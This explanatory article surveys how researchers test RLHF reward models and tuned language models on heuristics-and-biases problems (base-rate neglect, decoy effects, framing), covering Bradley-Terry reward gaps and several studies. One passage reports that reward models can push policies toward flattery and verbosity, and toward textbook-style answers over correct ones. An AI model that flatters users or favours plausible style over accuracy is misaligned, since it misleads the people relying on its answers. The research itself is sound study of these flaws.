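# Testing reward models on heuristics-and-biases problems

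## What a reward model is and what the test asks of it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that scores the answer. Developers use these scores to tune language models that already write fluent text, so that they give the kind of answers people want. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. A second model, the policy, then writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and developers adjust the policy so that its answers score higher.

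Psychologists have spent about fifty years collecting short problems that people get wrong in predictable ways. A researcher can test a reward model on these problems by writing several answers to each and seeing which one scores highest. That might be the wrong answer that people tend to choose, the right answer, or an answer that sounds like a psychology textbook. If the reward model favours a human error, a policy tuned against its scores could learn that error.

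### From comparisons to scores

To build the training data, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks a person which answer in each pair is better. Some interfaces let the rater declare a tie, while the one used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude offered eight grades of preference and no neutral option. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, most developers then discard the grades and keep only which answer won. In one of his examples, the rater sees the answer "Paris." beside a longer one, which adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The rater picks the longer one, but the label doesn't record why. For mathematics, developers can also build pairs without a rater's opinion by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one.

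To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the winning answer, $y_l$ for the losing one and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The assumption is that

$$P(\text{raters prefer } y_w \text{ to } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

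where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The difference $\Delta$ is the reward gap: the score of one answer minus the score of another answer to the same prompt. A gap of 0 predicts that raters will split evenly, a gap of 1 that about 73% of them will favour the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 that about 95% will.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the observed labels are as probable as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the derivation in two steps: multiply together the predicted probabilities of all the actual winners, then take the negative logarithm of the product. That yields the loss

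$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_w^i) - r(x_i,y_l^i)\big)$$

which training makes as small as it can. If the scores put the winner 3 points ahead, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss; if they put it 3 points behind, the pair adds about 3.05. The largest corrections therefore come from pairs that the current scores get wrong. The same guide lists what the single number leaves out. The formula has no room for a tie, and it squeezes every quality of an answer, safety and helpfulness and accuracy alike, onto one scale.

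During tuning, which comes next, the policy writes answers to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as.

### Why raw scores from different prompts do not compare

Suppose someone adds the same constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to one prompt. Both terms of the subtraction grow by $c(x)$, so the gap stays where it was:

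$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. The comparisons therefore contain no information about the overall level of scores for a prompt, and two reward models could agree on every pair even if one scored every answer to that prompt 10 points higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score has no probabilistic meaning and, in particular, is not the probability that an answer is correct.

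This example uses two prompts with invented scores. One asks for a lentil soup recipe, and the other asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer | Reward gap | Predicted share favouring the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Boiling water | −2.0 | −5.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Boiling water, 10 added to each score | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 95% |

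In the first two rows, even the worse recipe scores 8 points higher than the better explanation of boiling. Adding 10 to both boiling-water scores would put the better explanation above both recipes without changing the reward model's predictions. But the gaps between responses to the same prompt can be compared across prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the reward model predicts the preference between the two explanations more confidently than the one between the two recipes, with or without the added 10 points.

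However, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. If raters compared a recipe with an explanation, for example, the two constants would no longer cancel, and the data would start to determine the score levels of the two prompts relative to each other. Without such comparisons, raw scores from different prompts have no common zero. Comparing gaps between two reward models also requires some caution, because one model may spread its scores more widely, so the sign of a gap is safer to compare than its size.

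The constant can differ between prompts, which limits how researchers can test for bias. Many classic experiments use two versions of a problem, and a reward model receives each version as a separate prompt. If an option scores 4 in one version and 6 in the other, the difference may only reflect a change in the constant. Researchers therefore have to measure the gap between two answers' scores within each version and check whether that gap changes.

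### Three kinds of answer

The problems come from the heuristics-and-biases tradition, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. They proposed that people judge probabilities and weigh options using mental shortcuts (heuristics) that are quick and often good enough but fail in systematic ways (biases). To show a failure, researchers need a standard that does not depend on taste, so they use logic, probability theory and the requirement that choices be consistent. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), a study of language models, defines these biases by how judgments depart from the rational ideal as the context changes. Some problems can show the error with a single answer. Others need a control version and a treatment version, which differ only in the feature that experimenters expect to cause the bias.

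Base-rate neglect is the habit of giving too little weight to how common something is. Testing for it requires only one version of a problem. For example, suppose 1% of a factory's parts are faulty, and a scanner flags 90% of the faulty parts and 10% of the sound ones. If the scanner flags a part, how likely is it that the part is faulty?

Out of 1,000 parts, 10 are faulty, and the scanner flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 sound parts. So 9 of the 108 flagged parts are faulty, or about 8%. The tempting answer is 90%, but that is the share of faulty parts that the scanner flags, not the chance that a flagged part is faulty.

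A researcher could offer a reward model these four answers, with scores that are again invented:

| | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | "About 90%, because the scanner catches 90% of faulty parts." | 0.5 |
| B | "About 8%, because most flagged parts are sound." | 0.9 |
| C | "This is a classic case of base-rate neglect. People focus on the scanner's accuracy and overlook how rare faults are. Bayes' theorem combines the two and gives about 8%." | 2.4 |
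| D | The same explanation as C, ending "and gives about 90%." | 2.1 |

Answer A is the bias-consistent answer, the one that a known human bias leads people to give. Answer B is the normatively correct answer, the one that probability theory requires. C and D are both textbook-style explanations, meaning that they name the bias and explain it as a teacher would. The label describes only how an answer is written, so it applies to D even though D's conclusion is wrong.

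Saying that a reward model "prefers" an answer is shorthand for a positive reward gap, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers are compared. A researcher who compared only C with A would find a gap of 1.9, a predicted preference of 87%, and might conclude that the reward model handles base rates very well. But C differs from A in length and vocabulary as well as conclusion. With style held roughly fixed, the correct conclusion adds 0.4 to the reward in the short answers (B over A) and 0.3 in the long ones (C over D). D, the wrong answer in textbook style, scores 1.2 higher than B, the correct short answer. These scores would describe a reward model that favors correct answers slightly and textbook style strongly.

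Wording may matter too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes in its summary of the psychology that people often neglect base rates when a problem states probabilities and do better when it gives natural frequencies, meaning counts like the 9 parts out of 108. This is a reason to test a reward model with both wordings before drawing conclusions from either.

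### Two questions, and why the policy's behaviour settles neither

It is worth finding out what the reward model prefers on problems like these, and whether that preference predicts how a policy's biases change when developers tune the policy against the reward model's scores.

The result on the first is hard to predict without testing, because a reward model's training could push it either way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that raters' biases probably affect their comparisons and make it harder for a reward model to learn what people would endorse on reflection. Raters are also inconsistent. In an analysis of harm ratings, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that 16.7% of the 281 observations on pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points. However, automatically built mathematics pairs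 favour correct solutions, and the base model, the pretrained network from which developers build a reward model, was probably trained on the famous problems and their published solutions.

The size of the reward gap matters as much as its sign. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* with Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options. Jev is not described as a reward model, but the same point about measurement applies. In a sunk-cost problem, where money already spent should not affect whether to invest more, Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses, so counting its choices would show no bias. But mentioning the earlier spending raised the probability Jev gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original wording, and from zero to about 9% in an adapted one. A reward gap can also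 change size without changing sign, and this matters because tuning uses the scores themselves.

The second question is about change, so it requires measuring the policy before and after tuning. For problems with two versions, the usual measure is a bias score, which is how often the policy chooses the target answer in the treatment version minus how often it does so in the control version. A reward gap might fail to predict the change for ordinary reasons. If the policy rarely writes the bias-consistent answer, a high score has little to reinforce. The penalty for departing from the starting model may preserve the policy's original behavior, or the training prompts may contain nothing that resembles a bias problem. This is a familiar worry in RLHF. Developers judge a reward model by how accurately it classifies preferences, and Lambert calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because their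 actual goal is a good policy.

Most of the literature tests finished policies, which is simpler than testing reward models. But pretraining, instruction tuning (further training on example requests and responses) and reward all affect a finished policy, and its answers don't show which stage produced them. For example, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that framing effects in seven language models ran in the opposite direction to the human effect, and any of the three stages might have caused this.

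A bias that seems to come from human raters may well come from pretraining. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed other people's behaviour even when the prompt made clear that the behaviour revealed nothing about what those people liked. It suggests that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling, because models imitate the errors the papers describe.

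*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the best attempt to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning. The researchers began with two models that instruction tuning had moved in opposite directions on the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes. T5's bias score had gone from 0.09 to 0.17, and OLMo's from 0.00 to −0.13. The models differed in both their pretraining and their instruction data, so this contrast alone could not show which was responsible. The researchers then swapped the instruction datasets, retrained each model with three random seeds, and compared the results over 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. The experiment involved no reward model, so it does not measure how much a reward stage would add, but it does show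 how easily one could attribute to tuning a bias that was already latent in the pretrained model.

### What researchers have tried so far

There is separate evidence for parts of the chain from rater to reward model to policy. For the reward model, the most direct evidence comes from scoring selected answers with models that other developers trained for general use and released. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They argue that reward models are worth studying because they encode preferences more directly than a tuned policy, whose answers also reflect its training to refuse and the penalty for drifting from its starting model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) audited five reward models on question-answering and mathematics items, with attention to features of style. Neither study covers the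 full range of classic judgment problems.

Evidence about how a reward model affects the policy comes from experiments that change the reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) tuned the same policies against an original reward model and an edited one, and found less verbosity and flattery with the edited scores. Those are faults of style, though, and errors about probability may not carry over to the policy in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how a systematic shift in raters' judgments could change the fitted reward gaps and, through them, the policy, but notes that nobody has measured the size of this effect in real systems.

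As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole test, which involves giving ready-made reward models decoy, framing, conjunction and syllogism problems with all three kinds of answer, then measuring a policy tuned against the same models. The literature is large and grows weekly, so such a study may have been overlooked.

The closest study is *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned multiple-choice bias items, including base-rate and conjunction problems, into pairs of one correct and one bias-consistent answer. They trained a reward model on labels that mostly favoured the biased answer, then tuned a policy against it. The experiment covers the path from label to policy. But the researchers simulated the labels and built the reward model for the experiment, so its preferences are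 weak evidence about those of reward models already in use. Their main measure is how often the tuned policy answers correctly. Because each item has only two answers, the experiment cannot detect a preference for textbook-style explanations.

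## Decoy problems: a bias that no single answer reveals

The factory-parts problem has a right answer, but many other classic problems ask people what they would choose, and more than one answer can be reasonable. In these problems, the mistake appears only when a preference changes, for no good reason, between two versions of the same choice. The decoy effect is the standard example.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. In their beer example, one six-pack (the target) costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while another (the competitor) costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. A third six-pack (the decoy) costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. Nobody has a reason to prefer the decoy to the target, which costs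 the same and is better, but the decoy is cheaper than the competitor. In general, a decoy is worse than the target on at least one attribute and better on none, but it is better than the competitor on at least one.

Huber and colleagues found that adding an option could make an existing option more popular, which most theories of choice at the time assumed could not happen. Adding a decoy raised the target's share of choices by about 9 percentage points on average, although students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time. When 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier choices.

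The decoy's effect depended on its position. Decoys that were weaker than the target on its weak attribute, like the beer rated 40, added 13 points. Decoys that matched the target on that attribute and fell between the two original options on the other added only 4. A rating of 40 may make the difference between 50 and 70 look smaller. People may also compare options in pairs, which gives the target an easy win that the competitor doesn't get. Later consumer research found the effect mainly when numbers described the products, and seldom when people could taste or see them. This limits the effect's importance for shops, but the problems given to reward models consist of text and numbers anyway.

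### Measuring a decoy effect in reward scores

*Instructed to Bias* uses a decoy problem about phones. In the control version, Brand 1 costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and Brand 2 costs $350 and has a rating of 60. The treatment version adds Brand 3, which costs $438 and also has a rating of 60. Brand 3 is a decoy for Brand 2 because it costs $88 more for the same quality.

Whether 20 points of quality are worth $220 depends on the buyer, so a reward model can score either "Brand 1" or "Brand 2" higher without making a mistake. A preference for Brand 2 in the treatment version doesn't show a bias either, since the reward model might favour Brand 2 without the decoy too. Consistency requires only that adding Brand 3 not change the preference between the other two. This standard is a little less strict than a rule of probability, because a buyer could take Brand 3 as a hint that phones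 of this quality usually cost more, which would make Brand 2 look like a bargain.

Write $x_0$ for the control prompt, $x_1$ for the treatment prompt, $y_t$ for the answer that picks the target and $y_c$ for the answer that picks the competitor. Each version has its own reward gap:

$$G_0 = r(x_0,y_t) - r(x_0,y_c), \qquad G_1 = r(x_1,y_t) - r(x_1,y_c)$$

The decoy effect is the difference between them:

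$$D = G_1 - G_0$$

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the gap between them, so it doesn't affect $D$. A positive $D$ means the decoy moved the reward model towards the target. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, each gap is the logarithm of the predicted odds that raters prefer the target to the competitor, so the decoy multiplies those odds by $e^D$.

Here is the calculation with invented scores:

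| | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Brand 1 (competitor) | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Brand 2 (target) | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Brand 3 (decoy) | not offered | 1.1 |
| Gap, target minus competitor | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Predicted share favouring the target over the competitor | 40% | 60% |

$D$ is 0.8, so the odds in favour of Brand 2 rise by a factor of about 2.2.

The preferred brand changes here, but a decoy effect doesn't require that, as with Jev's answers to the sunk-cost problem. If the gap went from 1.5 to 2.3, $D$ would again be 0.8, and the reward model would prefer Brand 2 both times. If the gap stayed at 1.5, the reward model would clearly prefer the expensive phone but show no decoy effect.

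A preference for the decoy itself is a separate error, which the treatment version alone can reveal. Brand 3 is plainly a worse purchase than Brand 2, so "Brand 3" should score lower, and in the table it does, by 3.5 points. If it had scored 5.0 instead of 1.1, the reward model would favor the worst deal on the list, but $D$ would still be 0.8. A researcher therefore needs to report both $D$ and the difference between the scores for "Brand 2" and "Brand 3".

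The decoy also has to be in the prompt. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so adding "Brand 3" as a candidate answer without listing the phone in the question could not change the scores of the other two. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested models that sort texts into categories. They measured how much the log-odds between the right category and its strongest rival shifted when another category was added to the list. The typical shift was between 0.01 and 0.03 in Kev-4B, a small model that scores each category independently, and between 0.70 and 1.10 in a language model that read the whole list in its prompt. A reward model scores answers one at a time, as Kev-4B scores categories, but it also reads the prompt, so a decoy listed there can change the gap between the other two answers' scores.

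A textbook-style answer that begins "Brand 3 is a decoy" makes no sense in the control version, so it can't be part of $D$, which requires the same two answers in both versions. A researcher can still write the answer twice, once recommending Brand 1 and once recommending Brand 2, and compare the two within the treatment version. Naming the decoy effect doesn't make Brand 1 the correct choice, because a buyer who would have preferred Brand 2 even without the decoy should still buy it.

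### What *Instructed to Bias* measured

*Instructed to Bias*, which appeared in 2023 and in a journal in 2024, tested policies and pretrained models, not reward models. For the decoy effect, the researchers wrote four prompt templates and filled them with frying pans, phones, cars and real estate at realistic American prices. Each decoy differed from the target by 25% or 50% in price, by 10 to 20 points in quality rating, or both. The researchers used every order of the options, which gave 432 control prompts and 5,184 treatment prompts. They calculated separate bias scores for problems in which the target was the more expensive option and problems in which it was the cheaper one.

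They tested the certainty effect in a similar way. In the control version of their example, Option A offers a 20% chance of $4,000 and Option B a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment version makes both chances four times as large, so A offers an 80% chance of $4,000 and B offers $3,000 for certain. Someone who weighs each prize by its probability should therefore choose the same letter both times, however much they dislike risk. People often switch from A to B, so B is the target option.

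The study compared three pretrained models with versions that developers had tuned further:

| Model | Stage | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Pretrained | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned with RLHF | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5 | Pretrained | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
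| Flan-T5 | Instruction-tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Mistral | Pretrained | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 |

The certainty scores rose with tuning in all three families, though the increase from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. The study also found higher scores after tuning for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The decoy results are much less consistent. Only three of the eight decoy scores for tuned models are positive, and one of those, Mistral-Instruct's 0.24, is an average across products, only some of which showed a significant effect.

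The researchers report that DaVinci almost always chose the last option, regardless of content. When the options are shown in every order, the target comes last in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option prompts. A model that always picks the last option would therefore score $1/3 - 1/2$, or about −0.17, very close to DaVinci's score. A model that chose at random would get the same result, so the negative scores do not mean that a decoy made its target less attractive. The reward-gap measure avoids this problem because it compares only the target and the competitor, so the decoy cannot take choices from either.

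Flan-T5's score of −0.18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, the model chose the more expensive target nearly 100% of the time, so adding a decoy could not raise its score above zero. When the list included an even more expensive decoy, the model sometimes chose that instead. The score therefore reflects the model's error in choosing a plainly worse option, and is little evidence of whether the decoy made the target more attractive.

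The pretrained models' low certainty scores are ambiguous too. Both versions of the certainty problem have two options, so a model that ignored the options' content would score 0.00, the same as one that chose consistently. Part of the rise after tuning could come from models starting to respond to the options at all. The researchers also had to measure the two groups differently, reading a pretrained model's choice from the probabilities it gave to a set of possible answers and a tuned model's choice from the text it wrote.

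A further test used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with one unrelated example question in each prompt. In this format, GPT-4 was more biased than text-davinci-003 on decoys with an expensive target (0.38 against 0.00) but less biased on certainty (0.20 against 0.43). The added example may also have affected the scores, since text-davinci-003 had scored 0.67 on certainty without it.

### Why the step from text-davinci-002 to 003 is weak evidence about reward

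The rise in the certainty score from 0.24 to 0.67 is the most striking result in the study, and human feedback is one possible explanation. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF but text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce example answers.

Human judgment had already shaped the earlier model, though, because it was trained on answers that people had written and on model outputs that had earned the top rating. That rating was 7 out of 7, according to a commenter relaying OpenAI's description in the LessWrong discussion *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human feedback, and the models may also differ in other respects. *Instructed to Bias* acknowledges that OpenAI published too little about its training to show whether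 RLHF alone increased the biases.

The study also did not examine the reward model. The reward model's scores may have favoured the certain option, or they may have been neutral while new training data or a change elsewhere in the process shifted the policy. Testing the first explanation would require measuring the reward gap between the certain and risky options in both versions, as well as the policy's choices before and after tuning. The bias may also have come from pretraining.

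### Newer decoy tests

The models in that study are now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) tested four more recent models on decoys in phone purchases, hiring, holiday plans and career choices. The scores were 0.036 for GPT-4o, −0.385 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.128 for Llama3-70B and 0.103 for Llama3-8B. Instructing GPT-4o to act as a conscientious person raised its score to 0.228.

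However, some of these decoys may not have been decoys. In the phone template, the decoy can cost $600 when the target costs $800 or $900, or have a 3,500 mAh battery when the target has a 3,000 mAh one. Such a phone is not worse in every respect, and a model could sensibly choose it. This makes GPT-4o-mini's large negative score especially hard to interpret.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) describes the closest parallel to the reward-gap measure. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation as its measure of risk. For models with public weights, they read the preference directly from the internal scores for the answers "A" and "B", where, as with reward scores, only the difference matters. The models rejected a third investment that was strictly worse than one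 of the others, but adding it could still change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, and the change affected the final choice only when the two options were nearly tied. The shift is a decoy effect in the sense of Huber and colleagues only when it favours the investment that beats the decoy.

A third option can also have the opposite effect. When Rajput and colleagues gave Jev an extra category that resembled the wrong answer, it took probability from the wrong answer and moved the log-odds towards the right answer by about 0.10. Their extra categories were similar to existing ones without being clearly worse, so the result doesn't rule out a decoy effect in Jev. A test for that effect needs options that are clearly worse than the target, because an option that is merely similar may compete with it.

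When an automated judge, a language model that developers use to evaluate answers, ranks several answers together, one of the answers can itself be a decoy. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test in which the judge ranks answers A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B in the same positions. The test checks whether the preference between A and B reverses, so it would miss a preference that became weaker or stronger without changing the order.

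Irrelevant alternatives can also affect a reward model earlier, through the training comparisons. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated RLHF on invented preferences. When the data covered only two options, the tuned policy almost always chose the one that the majority preferred. When the data also included a third, it almost always chose the other of the original two. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option one score that has to fit all the comparisons at once, so results against the third option can change the gap between the first two. A decoy test on the finished reward model would not detect this, because the distortion would be in both $G_0$ and $G_1$ and cancel out of $D$.

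## Framing problems: ten reward models asked for the best and the worst

Unlike a decoy problem, which adds an option, a framing problem keeps the same options and describes them in different words. In the standard example, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people and two programmes are available to fight it. Some people read that Programme A will save 200 people, while Programme B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people will die under Programme A, while under Programme B there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will.

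The outcomes are the same in both versions, but in the original study 72% of people chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% did when they read about deaths. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes the same problem with a scale from 1 (strongly favouring A) to 6 (strongly favouring B). The average answer was 2.85 in the gain version and 3.84 in the loss version, and a later round of the survey gave almost the same figures.

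Both programmes leave 200 people alive on average, and people can reasonably differ about whether to gamble, so neither is the correct choice. As with decoys, the error is to change preference between versions for no good reason.

Psychologists also use "framing" for a change in the question. Christian and colleagues describe an example from a 1993 paper by Shafir, Simonson and Tversky. One holiday has beautiful scenery but is expensive and far away, and the other is a local trip with no great strengths or weaknesses. People tend to pick the distant holiday whether they are asked which they would prefer or which they would cancel, apparently because they look for good features when choosing and bad features when cancelling. These answers conflict because there are only two holidays, so keeping one means cancelling the other.

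### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

The most direct evidence on framing in reward models comes from Christian and colleagues, who varied the question. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, including words, parts of words, emoji and scraps of computer code. Models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens in their vocabularies, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000. Limiting replies to one token made it practical to score every possible reply, which would be impossible with paragraphs.

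In January 2025, nine of the ten models were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The tenth was the leading 2-billion-parameter model, and the largest of the ten had 27 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the experiment with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

They then compared the scores with lists that rate the emotional tone of words, one of which runs from −5 to 5. For each reward model and prompt, they fitted one line relating tone to score for positive words and another for negative words. A steep line for positive words means a strongly positive word scores much higher than a mildly positive one. Because positive words are more frequent in English, they also tested whether common words scored higher, both before and after allowing for tone.

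| Question | Words with the steeper line | Reward models with this pattern | Models that scored common words higher | The same, allowing for tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | Positive | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Best thing ever | Positive | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | Negative | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The pattern for "worst" is much weaker than the other two, since only half the models show it. The models are also not ten independent tests, because they came from five developers and two families of base model, and two are versions of the same Skywork model. They still differed in what they rewarded. One 2-billion-parameter model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer put "freedom" first.

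The researchers compare the higher scores for common words to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things they have met often. They suspect that the preference comes from the base models, which the same group studied in 2026. After accounting for tone, the preference appeared in two models under "best" and eight under "worst", so its strength can depend on the prompt. In a bias test, the gap between two replies' scores might therefore change with the prompt just because one reply uses more common words.

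### Why "best" and "worst" do not test consistency

The two questions have different good answers, which is a simpler explanation for the change in slopes than the human-like framing effect Christian and colleagues describe. If the question asks for the greatest thing ever, "love" is a much better reply than "pleasant", so differences among positive words matter. "Murder" and "boredom" are both bad replies, and it hardly matters which is more unpleasant. If the question asks for the worst thing ever, "murder" is far better than "boredom", while "love" and "pleasant" are about equally wrong. A perfectly consistent grader could therefore produce the same slopes as these reward models.

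The result resembles the holiday example in that positive features count for more under a positive question, but it lacks the contradiction. With more than 100,000 possible replies, a word such as "spoon" can be a poor answer to both "best" and "worst".

The scores fit this reading. The researchers plotted each token's score for "best" against its score for "worst". Many tokens scored low on both, some scored high on one, and a few scored high on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The researchers conclude that the reward models do not treat "best" as the inverse of "worst", which seems right, but a sensible person wouldn't treat them as inverses either.

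Testing for the holiday contradiction would require a prompt with exactly two options. A researcher could describe both holidays, ask which one to keep in one version and which one to cancel in the other, and score the same two replies each time. The difference between the two rewards should change sign from one version to the other. If "the trip abroad" scored higher than "the local trip" under both questions, the reward model would be inconsistent in the same way people are.

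Christian and colleagues also worry that, because developers usually ask raters which answer is better, reward models might be good at telling excellent answers apart but poor at telling bad answers from terrible ones. There is some support for the second part of this concern. The researchers compared the models' scores with rankings of thousands of things and ideas by users of the website EloEverything. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.19 among the top 100 items and only 0.08 among the bottom 100.

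But the experiment changed only the question given to the reward models, so it cannot show that the question that raters answered is the cause. Under the Bradley-Terry model, "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" contribute the same loss. Asking raters for the worse answer would therefore change the reward model only if they then judged some pairs differently, which the holiday experiment suggests they might.

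### What one-word replies leave out

A one-word reply contains no reasoning, so this experiment can't distinguish a reward for a correct conclusion from a reward for a textbook-style explanation. The reward models were also probably trained mostly on longer answers, so single words are unusual inputs for them.

The researchers also looked for longer replies, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical. Replies stressing that the question is subjective scored well for both "best" and "worst", but especially for "worst", which the researchers suggest may reflect a general avoidance of negative content. The highest scores found were about 9.7 for "best" and 7.7 for "worst", but raw scores from different prompts have no common zero, so the difference is weak evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they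 did not formally test framing effects on longer replies.

### A stricter test with equivalent descriptions

To test framing in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, a researcher would score the same safe and risky replies under both descriptions. Write $x_g$ for the gain version, $x_l$ for the loss version, $y_r$ for the reply that chooses the risky programme and $y_s$ for the reply that chooses the safe one. The framing effect is the change in the reward gap:

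$$F = \big(r(x_l,y_r) - r(x_l,y_s)\big) - \big(r(x_g,y_r) - r(x_g,y_s)\big)$$

As in the decoy calculation, any constant specific to one prompt cancels. A positive $F$ means that the loss version moved the reward model towards the gamble, as it does with people. If the gap is −2.0 in the gain version and −0.8 in the loss version, the safe reply scores higher both times, but $F$ is 1.2, and the predicted share of raters who favour the gamble rises from 12% to 31%.

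The replies need neutral wording, such as "I would choose Programme A." A reply like "Save the 200" repeats the language of the gain version, so it might score higher there.

A textbook-style answer about framing makes sense in both versions of the problem, unlike an answer that names a decoy. The researcher can write it once recommending A and once recommending B, then recalculate $F$. If $F$ were 1.2 for the short replies and close to zero for the long ones, the explanation would be associated with more consistent scores. As with decoys, naming the effect would not make either recommendation correct.

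Scoring a reply that declines to choose would also be useful. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven language models on requests for high-stakes advice, in which the same probability was worded as a gain or a loss. The recommendation changed with the wording in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32%). In 1,301 of these, the advice went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". A test with only a safe and a risky reply could miss these shifts.

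Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, provide a good pattern for the prompts, although they tested finished language models, not reward models. They wrote four scenarios in which 600 people, thousands of dollars, machines or hectares were at risk. The safe option always kept a third, and the risky option kept either everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain and a loss version, so differences between topics could not be mistaken for framing effects. They also randomized the order of the options.

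All six models chose the safe option less often in the loss versions. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). All of them answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, which found that conversational models were sensitive to the frame while reasoning models were not. A standard reward model also produces its score without writing out any reasoning, which is a reason to run the test on reward models but doesn't show what the result would be.

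Writing two equivalent descriptions is harder than it looks. The gain version of the outbreak states that 200 people are saved for certain but doesn't mention the other 400, while the loss version states that 400 people will die. Chandramouli and Gernand warn that readers may not take these as exact complements. A more careful pair would be "200 will live and 400 will not" and "400 will die and 200 will not".

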